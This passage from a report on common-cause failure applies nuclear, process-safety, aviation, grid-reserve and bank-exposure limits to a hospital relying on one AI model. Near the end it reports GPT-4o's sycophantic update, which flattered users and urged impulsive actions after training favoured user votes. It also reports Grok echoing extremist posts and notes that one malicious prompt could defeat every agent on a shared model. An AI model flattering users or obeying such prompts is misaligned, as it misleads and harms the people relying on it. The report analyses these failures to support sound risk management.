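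ONR applies the same reasoning to risk calculations. When one control system provides several functions, an analyst may model their failures separately only if the analyst can reasonably claim that they are independent. Functions in the same control system are likely to fail together, so the analyst should include the loss of all of them at once as a credible event. A risk assessment for the hospital would therefore have to include a day on which all four tasks fail, even if no such day had ever occurred.

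A cap on credit limits how much protection against each hazard may rest on one system, but it does not limit how many hazards the system guards against, so it is not a cap on the system's share of critical work. To derive a cap on share from it, somebody has to choose a tolerable rate of harm. If a hospital could tolerate one uncaught dangerous error a year and could claim a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for its model, the model could be the only defence in 10,000 dangerous cases a year. With a claimed rate of 1 in 10, it could be the only defence in ten. This calculation uses only the average and ignores how many of the errors come on the same day. The principles come closer to addressing share in their general guidance, where ONR expects a safety case to show that safety does not depend unduly on a small set of features.

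ONR also warns its inspectors that operators may claim too much by combining small risk reductions from many low-grade computer systems, because the systems may share software faults that are hard to find. The combined credit for such systems should be no better than about 1 in 10 in any one accident sequence. A hospital that listed an AI triage check, an AI bed check and an AI roster check as three separate safeguards would be making the kind of claim this rule is meant to prevent.

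### Chemical plants and the factor of ten

Chemical plants and refineries commonly use layer of protection analysis, which starts from an event that could cause an accident and lists the protective layers that might prevent the accident. Each layer has a risk reduction factor. A layer that fails once in ten demands has a factor of 10, and an analyst multiplies the factors of independent layers.

A plant's ordinary control system can count as a protection layer, but IEC 61511, the international safety standard for the process industries, limits the credit an analyst can give it. According to Kenexis, a process-safety consultancy whose president sits on a committee that works on the standard, the analyst may credit each control-system layer with reducing risk by a factor of at most 10. The analyst may count two such layers, or only one further layer if a fault in the control system started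 the event.

In an example from Kenexis, a runaway reaction in a refinery's hydrocracker could release large amounts of hydrogen and hydrocarbons. Events that could start one occur at least once in ten years, and the plant often needs to reduce the risk by a factor of 10,000 or more. With a 10,000-fold reduction, the accident would occur about once in 100,000 years. The table shows how much of this reduction must come from outside the control system. Strict counting allows the control system to appear only once in the sequence, either as the cause or as a protection layer. Lenient counting allows it to appear twice, which is the most that IEC 61511 permits.

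| What started the event | Counting | Most the control system can contribute | Reduction needed from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| The control system | Strict | none | 10,000 |
| The control system | Lenient | 10 | 1,000 |
| Something else | Strict | 10 | 1,000 |
| Something else | Lenient | 100 | 100 |

The control system can supply at most two of the four factors of ten, and equipment outside it has to supply the other two. If instruments of any kind have to provide the whole 10,000-fold reduction, the standard also requires the operator to look again for a safer process or a safeguard without instruments, and to re-examine the causes of failure that the instruments share. The operator may rely on instruments alone only as a last resort, and then has to quantify those dependencies.

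The dispute between strict and lenient counting is about the logic solver, the processor that reads the sensors and decides what to do. Two layers can have separate sensors and valves but share that processor. Petro Solutions' *Guidelines for Counting Multiple Functions in One BPCS as IPLs* treats strict counting as the conservative default. It accepts lenient counting where the other components are independent, records show that the logic solver is reliable, and access controls limit human error. The case for leniency is that the logic solver is rarely the part that fails. *Applicability of LOPA Summation on Scenarios with Multiple Bpcs Failure* reports that it fails at least a hundred times less often than sensors and final elements such as valves.

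Suppose each layer fails once in ten demands, and the shared processor causes one in a hundred of those failures, so the processor fails once in 1,000 demands. Two layers then reduce risk by a factor of about 93, close to the 100 that lenient counting allows. Three layers give about 510 instead of the 1,000 expected if they were fully independent, and four give about 910 instead of 10,000. No number of layers on that processor can do better than 1,000. Kenexis reached the same practical conclusion using fault trees, which are diagrams that trace how component failures combine. It found that two layers sharing only a processor can reach a factor of 100 but not 1,000.

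The argument for lenient counting does not apply to an AI model that does several tasks, because the model takes the place of the logic solver and may well be the part most likely to fail. If it caused nine in ten of each layer's failures, two layers together would reduce risk by a factor of about 11, hardly more than one layer alone. An organisation would need evidence that its model fails far less often than the equipment and staff around it before it could count two of the model's functions as separate layers.

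IEC 61511 also does not count a "hot backup" controller, which runs alongside the main one and takes over when it fails, as independent. The two controllers share hardware, built-in software and the mechanism that switches between them. The backup also takes over only when a failure is detected, so it does not protect against silent failures. Kenexis says that control systems sold as redundant usually have only this kind of standby.

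For these reasons, plants normally keep the whole safety shutdown system, from sensors to valves, separate from the control system. The 61508 Association (2023) lists reducing shared-cause failures as the first reason, followed by practical ones. Engineers can change the control system without touching the safety system, and they have less to analyse when showing that the safety system works. A hospital could get the same benefit by keeping its last check on a prescription outside the model it updates most often.

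Rules like these work only if analysts follow them. Process Improvement Institute's *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026), by the originators of layer of protection analysis (LOPA), estimates that analysts have probably done several million LOPA studies. It also reports many abuses of the method, some now ingrained across the chemical industry.

### Aircraft and the single failure

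Under European and American certification rules for large aircraft, a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, which regulators usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

A design can appear to meet the single-failure rule and still break it if two apparently separate failures have the same cause. Aircraft engineers therefore search for shared causes. They inspect each zone of the aircraft for equipment that one leak or loose part could damage together. They work through outside threats, such as fire, bird strike or a burst engine disc, and trace everything that each could damage. They also look for errors in design, manufacture or maintenance that could affect all the backups, such as the missing O-rings on Eastern Air Lines Flight 855.

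In the hospital, the rule would forbid any arrangement in which a failure of the model alone could cause a catastrophe, even if the model were 99.9999% accurate. The model could still do a task where its errors might be catastrophic, but only with an independent way to catch them. Under the rule, a total failure of the model counts as one failure, no matter how many tasks stop.

Software doesn't fit this scheme well, because a design error is present in every copy from the start. Aircraft regulators address such errors mainly by requiring more rigorous development for more critical software. Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators require a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can prove that the software achieves it, certify the software by another, insufficient method. They admit that some people called this a caricature. Strigini (2025) recalls Littlewood asking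 in the 1980s how Airbus had turned a requirement of one catastrophic failure in a billion into a claimed fact. Strigini also acknowledges that scheduled air travel has been remarkably safe. That record supports the industry's practice as a whole, including its pilots, backups and investigations, but it doesn't show how much of the safety came from the software.

### Why testing runs out

These caps exist largely because the evidence for high reliability is so expensive to collect. Suppose a system fails on each demand with probability p, and its makers run n tests that are independent and representative of real use. The probability that it passes them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 99% confident that the failure probability is no higher than p, the makers need a run of successes so long that a system with that failure probability would have at most a 1% chance of achieving it:

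(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.01

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.01)/ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.01) is −4.605, so n must be at least about 4.6/p. The table applies this to the hospital's triage at 2,000 decisions a day.

| Failure probability to show | Failure-free tests needed | Time to collect them from triage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 2.3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 | 23 days |
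| 1 in 100,000 | 460,515 | 230 days |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 6,300 years |

ONR's figure of about 46,000 tests for a claim of 1 in 10,000 comes from the second row. At 50% confidence, which ONR considers appropriate for some risk models, about 7,000 would be enough. A single failure raises the number needed at 99% confidence to about 66,000, provided the system is left unchanged. If its makers correct the fault, they have to test the new version.

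The tests would take twenty-three days to run, and somebody also has to know the right answer to each one. If a senior nurse took three minutes to judge each triage decision, judging all 46,050 would take about 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Computers can now run simulated tests very quickly, as Littlewood and Strigini observed, so the main doubt has moved from the number of tests to whether the simulation and the method of judging answers can be trusted.

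Direct testing is an impractical way to show that a system meets aviation's reliability targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy on test would take over a million years on average to fail, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would still take 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined other kinds of evidence too, including backups and good engineering practice. They found limits to each kind and concluded that even the combined evidence often fell several orders of magnitude short of what critical applications needed.

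Other writers have often cited that paper as the source of a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini deny having proposed one, and say it would be absurd to apply the same limit to every system. A nuclear protection system can in principle be a few lines of code, whereas air traffic control runs on a vast network of interacting programs. The reliability anyone can credibly claim depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. A cap of 1 in 10,000 is therefore a regulator's rule for a certain class of system, and it does not establish the right cap for an AI model.

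A shared cause such as a bad update may affect every decision made on the same day, so 46,050 decisions over 23 days are only 23 trials of that risk. To show with 99% confidence that days of total failure occur less than once in 1,000 days, a hospital would need 4,603 days, or 12.6 years, with no such day. Showing a rate below once in 10,000 days would take 126 years. Running more copies of the model doesn't reduce the time needed, because the same update reaches all of them. The hospital can test for causes it knows about, for instance by running each update on old patient records before release, but not for causes that nobody has thought of.

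### Models that change often

Test results apply only to the version tested. ONR expects the tested configuration to be identical to the one in use, and engineers to analyse and retest any modified software. A hospital that updated its model every week and wanted to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for each version would need 2.4 million checked decisions a year.

The interval between updates therefore limits how much reliability the hospital can claim. If the model changes every 30 days and staff check 1% of its triage decisions, they will have checked 600 when the next version arrives. Even if all 600 were right, the hospital could claim only that the error rate is below about 1 in 130, at 99% confidence, and only on the version's last day. This favours freezing the versions that do critical work, or at least updating them much less often than the rest.

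Engineers can carry some evidence from one version of a system to the next by using reliability growth models, which predict the failure rate of a corrected program from the faults found so far. Butler and Finelli tested whether these models could make the billion-to-one target feasible. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 with one fault removed to 0.0008 with six removed. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The models can help with more modest targets, but they assume that each change removes a fault and adds none. Retraining a machine-learning model changes its behaviour on many inputs at once, with no guarantee that every change is an improvement.

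ONR accepts this kind of statistical testing only for systems that respond to separate demands, and each test has to begin with the system in the same state. An AI agent that works all day and remembers earlier cases doesn't meet these conditions, because its answer to one patient may depend on the patients before.

### Evidence other than testing

Testing is only part of the case for software's reliability. For nuclear systems, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation asks for evidence that the software was produced to a very high standard, and then for an independent team to examine the finished product using different methods from its makers. For the most critical systems, this examination includes static analysis, in which engineers check the code for faults without running it. An operator that can't run 46,000 tests may therefore still build a strong case.

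This reply is weaker for large AI models. Their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, which nobody can read the way an engineer reads a program. An organisation that rents a model from a vendor often can't even examine those numbers. ONR expects a nuclear operator to make reasonable efforts to obtain a supplier's source code and to justify any failure to get it.

Even for ordinary software, it is unclear how much good practice improves reliability. Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence that recommended practices produce reliable systems, and no agreement among users of IEC 61508 on what failure probability to credit to a system that follows them. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that where they can,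 merely following a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest that proofs and reviews are better evidence for a different claim, that a program has no relevant faults at all. Littlewood and John Rushby used this idea to derive a rule for two channels. If channel A fails on a demand with probability p, and channel B contains a fault with probability f, the probability that both fail is at most p × f. The rule doesn't depend on whether the two channels tend to fail on the same cases, because a faultless program doesn't fail on any case. But p and f are uncertain. An expert has to estimate them, and a mistaken assumption could make both estimates too low.

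The hospital could use this by adding a short, separate program that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum for the patient's age and weight. If the AI model misses one in 1,000 overdoses and the short program has a 1% chance of containing a fault, at most about one overdose in 100,000 gets past both. No realistic amount of testing on the model alone would support that figure while the model kept changing. But the program counts as "faultless" only if its table of maximum doses and the data it reads are also correct. It has to read each patient's age from the original record, because if it took the age from the AI model, the faulty update that made the model misread ages would defeat both channels.

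## Limits on the loss that one failure may cause

A cap on reliability credit stops designers from assuming that one system almost never fails. Grid operators and bank supervisors instead assume that any power station or borrower may fail at any time, however good its record, and they limit the loss that the rest of the system would have to absorb.

### Reserve and the largest unit

Generation on an electricity grid has to match demand from second to second. Great Britain's grid runs at a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz), or cycles a second. If a power station suddenly disconnects, the frequency falls across the whole grid, and batteries and other generators have to make up the missing power within seconds. The grid operator pays them to stand ready, and the power they can add is called reserve. If the frequency still drops to 48.8 Hz, relays automatically start to cut off some customers to keep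 the whole grid from collapsing.

A power grid's reserve has to match the largest loss that one credible event can cause. Suppose a grid has thirty stations of 600 megawatts (MW). A reserve of 600 MW covers the failure of any one of them. Adding a station of 1,800 MW triples the reserve needed whenever that station runs at full power, although it supplies only about 9% of the output. Three more stations of 600 MW would supply the same power without any extra reserve. A second 1,800 MW station wouldn't increase the reserve further, provided the two don't fail together.

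A bigger loss also makes the frequency fall faster. The rotors in power stations slow the fall by giving up some of their rotational energy, which engineers call inertia. The initial rate of fall, in hertz per second, is the lost power times the normal frequency of 50 Hz, divided by twice the stored energy. The *Frequency Risk and Control Report* (2025) from the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Great Britain's grid, limits this rate to 0.5 Hz per second for a future loss of 1,800 MW. That requires 90,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy, since 1,800 × 50/(2 × 90,000) = 0.5. The failure itself removes about 12,000 megawatt-seconds, so the grid needs 102,000 beforehand. NESO expects to spend about £101 million a year on meeting this minimum and £25 million on its main fast reserve.

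Great Britain's planning standard requires engineers to design a power station's connection so that the faults listed in the standard cannot disconnect more than 1,320 MW, or 1,800 MW for certain less frequent faults. Until 2014 the limits were 1,000 MW and 1,320 MW. *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions* (Bell, 2026), an independent review for the energy regulator Ofgem, explains that the limits rose to fit the reactors planned for Hinkley Point C. The users of the transmission network share the cost of the additional reserve that higher limits require, so the owner of a large unit pays only part of it. An AI vendor is in a similar position when its model takes on more of a hospital's work, because the hospital has to pay for the staff who could take over.

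The planning limits apply to the design of connections. In daily operation, NESO covers the largest loss that could occur under forecast conditions. It can buy more reserve, keep more inertia on the grid, or reduce the possible loss by paying the largest unit to produce less. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report Data Handbook* (2025) lists fixed amounts of 500 MW and 200 MW for ordinary fluctuations and up to 250 MW of a reserve that responds within 30 seconds. The rest comes from Dynamic Containment, a faster service that relies on batteries and is sized to the largest expected loss. A hospital could also adjust its largest possible loss from hour to hour, for example by giving its model fewer tasks on nights when few pharmacists are on duty.

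### The blackout of 9 August 2019

On the afternoon of 9 August 2019, the operator held about 1,000 MW of reserve, enough to cover the largest single loss it expected. At 4.52 p.m., lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Protection equipment cleared the fault in about a tenth of a second, but the disturbance set off a series of losses. The table uses the figures that National Grid ESO, NESO's predecessor, published a month later.

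| What stopped | Power lost (MW) | Running total (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Small local generators that reacted to the voltage disturbance | 150 | 150 |
| Hornsea One offshore wind farm | 737 | 887 |
| Steam turbine at Little Barford gas-fired power station | 244 | 1,131 |
| Small local generators that reacted to the rapid fall in frequency | 350 | 1,481 |
| First gas turbine at Little Barford | 210 | 1,691 |
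| Second gas turbine at Little Barford | 187 | 1,878 |

The first four losses came within seconds of the strike and together exceeded the reserve by almost half. The frequency still stopped falling at 49.1 Hz and had begun to recover when the first gas turbine tripped, about a minute after the strike. The frequency then fell to 48.8 Hz, and relays cut off about 5% of the country's demand. This affected over one million customers, according to Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2026 Authority Decision* (2026). The operator restored the frequency in about five minutes, and everyone had power again within 45 minutes. Rail disruption lasted longer because dozens of trains of one design had shut down when the frequency fell, and many needed a technician to restart them.

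No single unit lost more than 737 MW, and Little Barford as a whole lost 641 MW. The operator had enough reserve to cover either loss alone, but not both plus the loss of the small generators. The voltage disturbance was a shared cause of the first three losses, and the others propagated from those. The falling frequency tripped more small generators, and at Little Barford steam pressure built up after the steam turbine stopped, until one gas turbine tripped and staff shut down the other. A somewhat lower limit on the size of each unit would not have prevented the blackout.

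According to Bell, the events of the last 20 years that triggered automatic disconnection in Great Britain involved correlated losses. A hospital could make the same mistake if it put each task on a separate AI system and kept only enough staff to take over any one of them. A change to the format of its patient records could then stop three systems at once.

### Weighing joint losses by probability and cost

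In response to the blackout, the grid standard was changed in 2020 to require the operator to publish a regular Frequency Risk and Control Report. The report compares the cost of preventing large frequency falls with their probability. Since the 2022 edition, it has included "simultaneous events", in which several units fail at once or too close together for staff to restore the reserve in between.

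NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026) describes the calculation. For a given amount of reserve and inertia, NESO calculates the largest loss the grid could take in each half-hour without the frequency falling below a chosen threshold. It then compares this figure with each possible loss, single or joint, and adds up the probabilities of the losses that exceed it.

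Under the 2025 policy, NESO covers the loss of any single unit and the small generators that the loss would trip, but it doesn't cover every joint loss. Full cover would cost about £20 million more a year and would sometimes require up to 3,000 MW of Dynamic Containment, far more than the market can supply. In the 2022 edition, the estimate for full cover was £370 million, because the operator then planned to change the output of power stations instead of buying fast response. Whether a joint loss is worth covering therefore depends on both its probability and the price of reserve.

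NESO decided to buy a fixed extra amount of Dynamic Containment and compared several sizes. The last column of the table shows the cost of each additional 100 MW divided by the number of falls below 49.2 Hz it would prevent in a year. These figures are approximate because NESO rounded its figures for how often these falls would occur.

| Extra reserve | Extra cost a year | Falls below 49.2 Hz | Falls below 48.8 Hz | Cost of the last 100 MW per fall below 49.2 Hz prevented |
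|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | once in 7 years | once in 26 years | – |
| 100 MW | £1.61m | once in 13 years | once in 29 years | £26m |
| 200 MW | £3.23m | once in 23 years | once in 30 years | £48m |
| 300 MW | £4.84m | once in 28 years | once in 31 years | £210m |
| 400 MW | £6.45m | once in 30 years | once in 32 years | £680m |

NESO chose 200 MW, after which each additional 100 MW prevents far fewer falls for the same money. But to decide where to stop, somebody has to say how much preventing a fall is worth. Bell points out that NESO's method has no way to judge what probability is acceptable, and recommends that the whole industry discuss that question.

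Ofgem at first refused to approve the policy, asking in its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2025) for more detail on the assumptions and clearer estimates of the probabilities. It approved the policy in May 2026, in its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026), and described the change as reducing the risk of a fall below 49.2 Hz from once in 7.3 years to once in 23. This overstates the improvement, because NESO's existing policy already included 100 MW of extra reserve, which by NESO's own figures brings the risk to about once in 13 years. In the earlier refusal, Ofgem had given once in 23 years as the risk before the change. The next report is due by April 2027.

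### How well the operator knows the probabilities

Ofgem had asked Bell whether the figure of once in 23 years was plausible. Bell could not tell from what NESO had published. He thought the general approach was sound and that NESO could safely reduce inertia, but joint losses are too rare for anyone to know their probability with much confidence.

After reviewing the failures of 2019 to 2024, NESO raised its estimate of how often large joint losses occur from once in 20 years to once in about 1.3 years. This alone raised the estimated risk of grid frequency falling below 49.2 Hz from once in 27 years to once in 7.3, before counting any extra reserve. The revision corrected an estimate that had been too low by a factor of about fifteen; it did not reflect a more dangerous grid. NESO had made this error even though it had records of when each large unit had failed.

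On 14 March 2025, three generating units with a combined output of about 1,800 MW failed almost together. NESO takes this as support for its new estimate. It is fairly good evidence, because the probability of at least one such event in a year is about 52% at the new rate and 5% at the old one, a ratio of about ten to one. It is much weaker evidence on whether the true rate is once a year or once in three years.

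The estimates for the largest joint losses depend even more on judgement. NESO calculated a rate of once in 272 years from six years of records, but used once in 30 years to be cautious. An extra 200 MW of reserve would not prevent automatic disconnection after losses this large, so they account for almost all of the "once in 30 years" in the table. With the calculated rate, that figure would be less than once in 200 years. NESO's caution is sensible, but its estimate of how often customers will lose power in this way is mostly an assumption.

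Reserve units can also share a fault with the units they are supposed to replace, or with each other. Bell warns that power companies may use similar control software in many places, so one design error could affect them all. He wants NESO to publish evidence that Dynamic Containment works in a wide range of conditions. A hospital that keeps a second AI product in reserve needs the same kind of evidence for that product.

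### Counting connected borrowers as one

Bank supervisors handle part of this problem by deciding in advance which failures to count together. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the international standard-setter for banks, limits a bank's exposure to any one counterparty to 25% of its Tier 1 capital. A counterparty is a borrower or anyone else who may owe the bank money, and Tier 1 capital is mainly shareholders' funds that can absorb losses while the bank keeps operating. The limit is 15% for exposures between the largest internationally important banks. A good credit rating doesn't raise the limit, because the limit is meant to ensure that the bank survives even if the counterparty suddenly fails.

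The bank has to treat connected counterparties as one. Two counterparties are connected if one controls the other, for instance through a majority of the voting rights, or if financial trouble at one would probably make the other unable to pay. Signs of such dependence include one company earning at least half its income from the other, guaranteeing the other's debts, or sharing a source of funding that neither could easily replace. The bank has to look for such dependence whenever its exposure to a counterparty exceeds 5% of its Tier 1 capital.

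Suppose a bank with £1,000 million of Tier 1 capital lends £120 million to a builder, £90 million to a cement maker and £80 million to a haulage company. Its largest loan is 12% of that capital. The builder owns 60% of the cement maker, so the two count as one counterparty, with an exposure of 21%. If the haulage company also earns 70% of its income from the cement maker and couldn't replace that work, all three count as one. The bank's exposure to them is then £290 million, or 29%, which is £40 million over the 25% limit.

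The hospital group's measured share can change in the same way. Suppose it buys each of its four AI tools from a different vendor. Measured by risk reduction, triage accounts for 12% of the group's critical work, prescription checks for 9%, bed allocation for 2.5% and rostering for 1.5%. No vendor holds more than 12%, but if all four tools run on the same foundation model, that model holds 25%. A test based on ownership would miss this, because the vendors may have no financial ties. A more useful test for AI is whether a fault in one tool would probably appear in another.

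Copying the 25% limit would be a mistake, however, because it is a fraction of the bank's capital, not its lending. The hospital's equivalent of capital is the 12,000 decisions a day that its staff can take over. A quarter of that is 3,000, or 6% of the hospital's 50,000 daily critical decisions. The electricity rule requires enough reserve to cover the largest loss in full, so it would let one system make up to 12,000 decisions, or 24%. The hospital's model makes 35,000. Limiting each system to 25% of critical decisions would allow 12,500, slightly more than staff could take over.

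The connection test also classifies borrowers only as connected or unconnected. A recession can bankrupt many borrowers who are unconnected under the rule. A bank may lend just under the limit to each of ten such borrowers, for a total exposure of more than twice its capital. Supervisors rely on general capital requirements to cover that risk. The large-exposures rule also exempts lending to governments, even though a government's default could damage much of a bank's other business. A hospital would be similarly tempted to exempt a foundation model or cloud provider that it found hard to replace.

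### What such a limit needs

A limit on loss works only if people can measure different losses in the same unit, know how much reserve they have, and can tell which failures to count as one.

| | Electricity | Banking | Tasks held by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of loss | Megawatts | Money | No accepted unit; the share depends on the measure |
| Reserve | Power that the operator buys and monitors | Capital that the bank reports | Takeover capacity, which each organisation has to measure |
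| Test of connection | Tracing faults through the network, plus statistics on joint losses | Control and financial dependence | A list of shared components, if vendors disclose them |

The hospital could start by measuring the model's work in the staff time needed to replace it. If a pharmacist takes one minute to check a prescription, the 30,000 daily checks amount to 500 pharmacist-hours. If a nurse takes three minutes for each triage decision, the 2,000 decisions amount to 100 nurse-hours. The hospital would then need a separate limit for each skill. Staff time doesn't measure the harm from a delay, so triage would also need its own time limit.

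The reserve is the easiest of the three to establish, because the hospital can count its staff and practise without the model. The connection test is the hardest. A list of shared foundation models, data centres and data sources would help the hospital find possible shared causes, but wouldn't show how often they make several tasks fail together. Even NESO, with years of records, has trouble estimating that. Until the hospital has better evidence, it could follow the banks' approach and count all tools with the same foundation model as one system, although this would sometimes group tools that would have failed separately.

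### Losses that nobody notices

A serious objection to applying these rules to AI is that no signal comparable to the grid's frequency appears when a model starts giving wrong answers. A loss of power lowers the frequency everywhere at once, which starts the grid's reserve automatically. This works even when some measurements are wrong. Bell mentions a complaint that 2.8% of the power-flow meters on the transmission network send readings with the wrong sign, but the frequency still reveals a shortage. Banks fall somewhere in between, since a missed payment is obvious, but a bank can hide a bad loan for years by lending the borrower more money to pay the interest.

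The objection is right that a limit based only on takeover capacity does not control silent failures. The relevant loss from a silent failure is the number of wrong decisions made before somebody notices. This equals the number of decisions a day, times the fraction that the fault makes wrong, times the number of days until detection, so a hospital that detects faults faster can safely give the model more work. In the earlier example, a month-long fault in 2% of the prescription checks causes 18,000 wrong decisions. If the hospital can tolerate only 1,800, it has to detect the fault within three days or give the model no more than 3,000 checks a day.

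Late detection also makes the repair much larger. To find the 18,000 wrong results, staff might have to recheck all 900,000 prescriptions from that month. This would take 75 days even if the hospital devoted its entire takeover capacity of 12,000 decisions a day to rechecking.

Reviewing a random sample can shorten the delay. Suppose pharmacists independently review 500 of the model's prescription checks each day. At the model's usual error rate of 1%, they find about five errors a day. A fault that adds 2 percentage points raises this to about 15, and they would probably notice the increase within a day or two, after 600 to 1,200 wrong results. The pharmacists have to know the right answers and work from the original records, or they may repeat the model's mistake.

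Narrow faults are much harder to detect this way. If a fault affects only 0.1% of prescription checks, it adds one error to the sample every two days. The error count would take about 80 days to rise two standard deviations above normal, and by then the model would have made about 2,400 additional wrong decisions. The hospital can detect such faults sooner by taking more of its sample from patients for whom errors are especially dangerous, such as those with reduced kidney function, but only if it identifies the right groups beforehand.

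## Why an AI model's failures are linked across tasks and copies

An organisation has to know what its AI tools share before it can decide which to count as one system. The hospital's triage, prescription, bed and roster tools share nearly everything. Every copy of a model has the same learned numbers, called weights. The copies also run on the same vendor's servers and often start each conversation with the same written instructions. Because of these shared parts, six kinds of event can make several tasks fail.

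| Cause | Outage or silent failure | How fast it spreads | Tasks it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model update | Usually silent | Within about a day, unless the organisation delays it | All tasks on the new version |
| A changed instruction | Usually silent | Almost at once | All tasks that use the instruction |
| A fault in the servers | Either | From seconds to weeks | Tasks on those servers, sometimes on several models |
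| A weakness in every copy | Usually silent | Present from the start, harmful once the wrong input arrives | All tasks that receive such input |
| A learned behaviour that spreads between tasks | Usually silent | As soon as the retrained model is in use | Any task on that model |
| Withdrawal of the model | Outage | At once, or on an announced date | All tasks and backups on the model |

### A model update

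OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognised the problem on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day, when the faulty one had been in general use for about three days. The rollback took about 24 hours.

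The hospital's model makes 105,000 decisions in three days. If an update made it too agreeable, it might accept both a doctor's mistaken dose and a nurse's mistaken first guess at a patient's urgency. Those errors would look unrelated, even though the same update caused both. OpenAI describes only the effect on conversations, so we don't know how much such a change would harm work like this.

The update had passed OpenAI's tests. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. After the tests, OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users, and the measures it uses in such trials include the same votes. If people vote for answers that agree with them, the trial would have favoured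 flattery rather than exposed it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the trial users liked it.

A hospital that controls which version it uses can introduce an update gradually. If it moved only rostering to the new version for the first week, the update would affect 500 decisions a day that week instead of 35,000. But rostering might never reveal that the new version is over-agreeable, because staff don't discuss diagnoses with the rostering tool. The trial task has to resemble the dangerous tasks closely enough to show the same faults.

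### A changed instruction

Developers usually give a model a system prompt, written instructions that it receives before the user's first message. They can change the prompt without retraining the model, so a change can reach every conversation almost immediately. In April 2025, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to quickly reduce the harm a model was causing, before it began the slower work of replacing that model.

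A bad instruction spreads just as fast. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted extremist statements on the social network X. xAI said a software update had reactivated old instructions for the bot that replies to users' posts. One was to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the bot repeated extremist views from those posts. The update was active for 16 hours. Users could see the results because the posts were public, but a wrong instruction in a prescription checker might have no publicly visible effects.

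xAI said that the language model itself was not the cause. A task that used the same model with different instructions would have escaped this fault. The hospital's exposure therefore depends on how it writes its prompts. An error in the triage prompt affects only triage, but an error in a common preamble, such as a wrong rule for converting units, affects every tool that uses it.

### A fault in the servers

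Servers can cause silent failures as well as outages. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults in the systems that run its Claude models.

The first began on 5 August 2025, when Anthropic's software started sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misdirected. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September.

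The same model was much less affected when customers reached it through other companies' clouds. The share of misdirected requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The other two faults did not affect those services, but each affected more than one model on Anthropic's own service. One of them, which sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, affected Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4. A hospital that had divided its tasks between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 there would have had this fault in both halves. For server faults, "one system" can therefore include several models and exclude some copies of the same model.

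These faults also didn't make everything fail together. The third came from an error in the software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips, and the same request could succeed once and fail the next time. This is closer to the binomial failure rate model, in which a shock gives each component some chance of failing, than to the basic beta-factor model. But failures from the first fault were clustered, because once a wrong server had answered a request, it was likely to receive the follow-up questions too. A nurse who asked the model to check its own answer would probably have got the second answer from the same server.

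Anthropic took weeks to find the faults, partly because its tests missed the drop in quality. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the scores changed little. Each fault also caused different symptoms on different machines, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

A hospital would also have had trouble detecting the problem by sampling its own checks. Suppose that 0.8% of its 30,000 daily prescription checks went to the wrong servers, and a tenth of those came out wrong as a result, adding 24 errors a day. A daily review of 500 checks would normally find five errors, and the misrouting would add only one more every two or three days. The total would take about 125 days to rise two standard deviations above normal. If 16% of checks went to the wrong servers, as in the worst hour, the same review would find about 13 errors a day, and pharmacists would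 probably notice within a day or two.

### A weakness in every copy

Some faults are in a model from the start but do no harm until a certain input arrives. If the model misjudges patients with reduced kidney function, every copy misjudges them. One such patient may then receive both a wrong triage score and a wrong dose, and a second copy asked to check the dose will probably approve it. *Scaling Sameness*, by the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, points out that this kind of failure can look exactly like agreement between independent reviewers. The institute also warns that a single malicious prompt or unusual case can make all agents on a shared model fail at the same time.

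Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call this "monoculture collapse" in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* and list it separately from cascading failures, their term for propagation.

When an attacker finds the weakness, past failure rates become a poor guide to future ones. Kidney patients arrive at a fairly steady rate, which the hospital can measure, but an attacker can send the harmful input to every task at once and choose a night when few pharmacists are on duty. Electricity and banking rules limit the largest loss. Such limits suit this case better than a calculation from average frequencies, because they are set as if the loss will happen.

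### Training that spreads from one task to others

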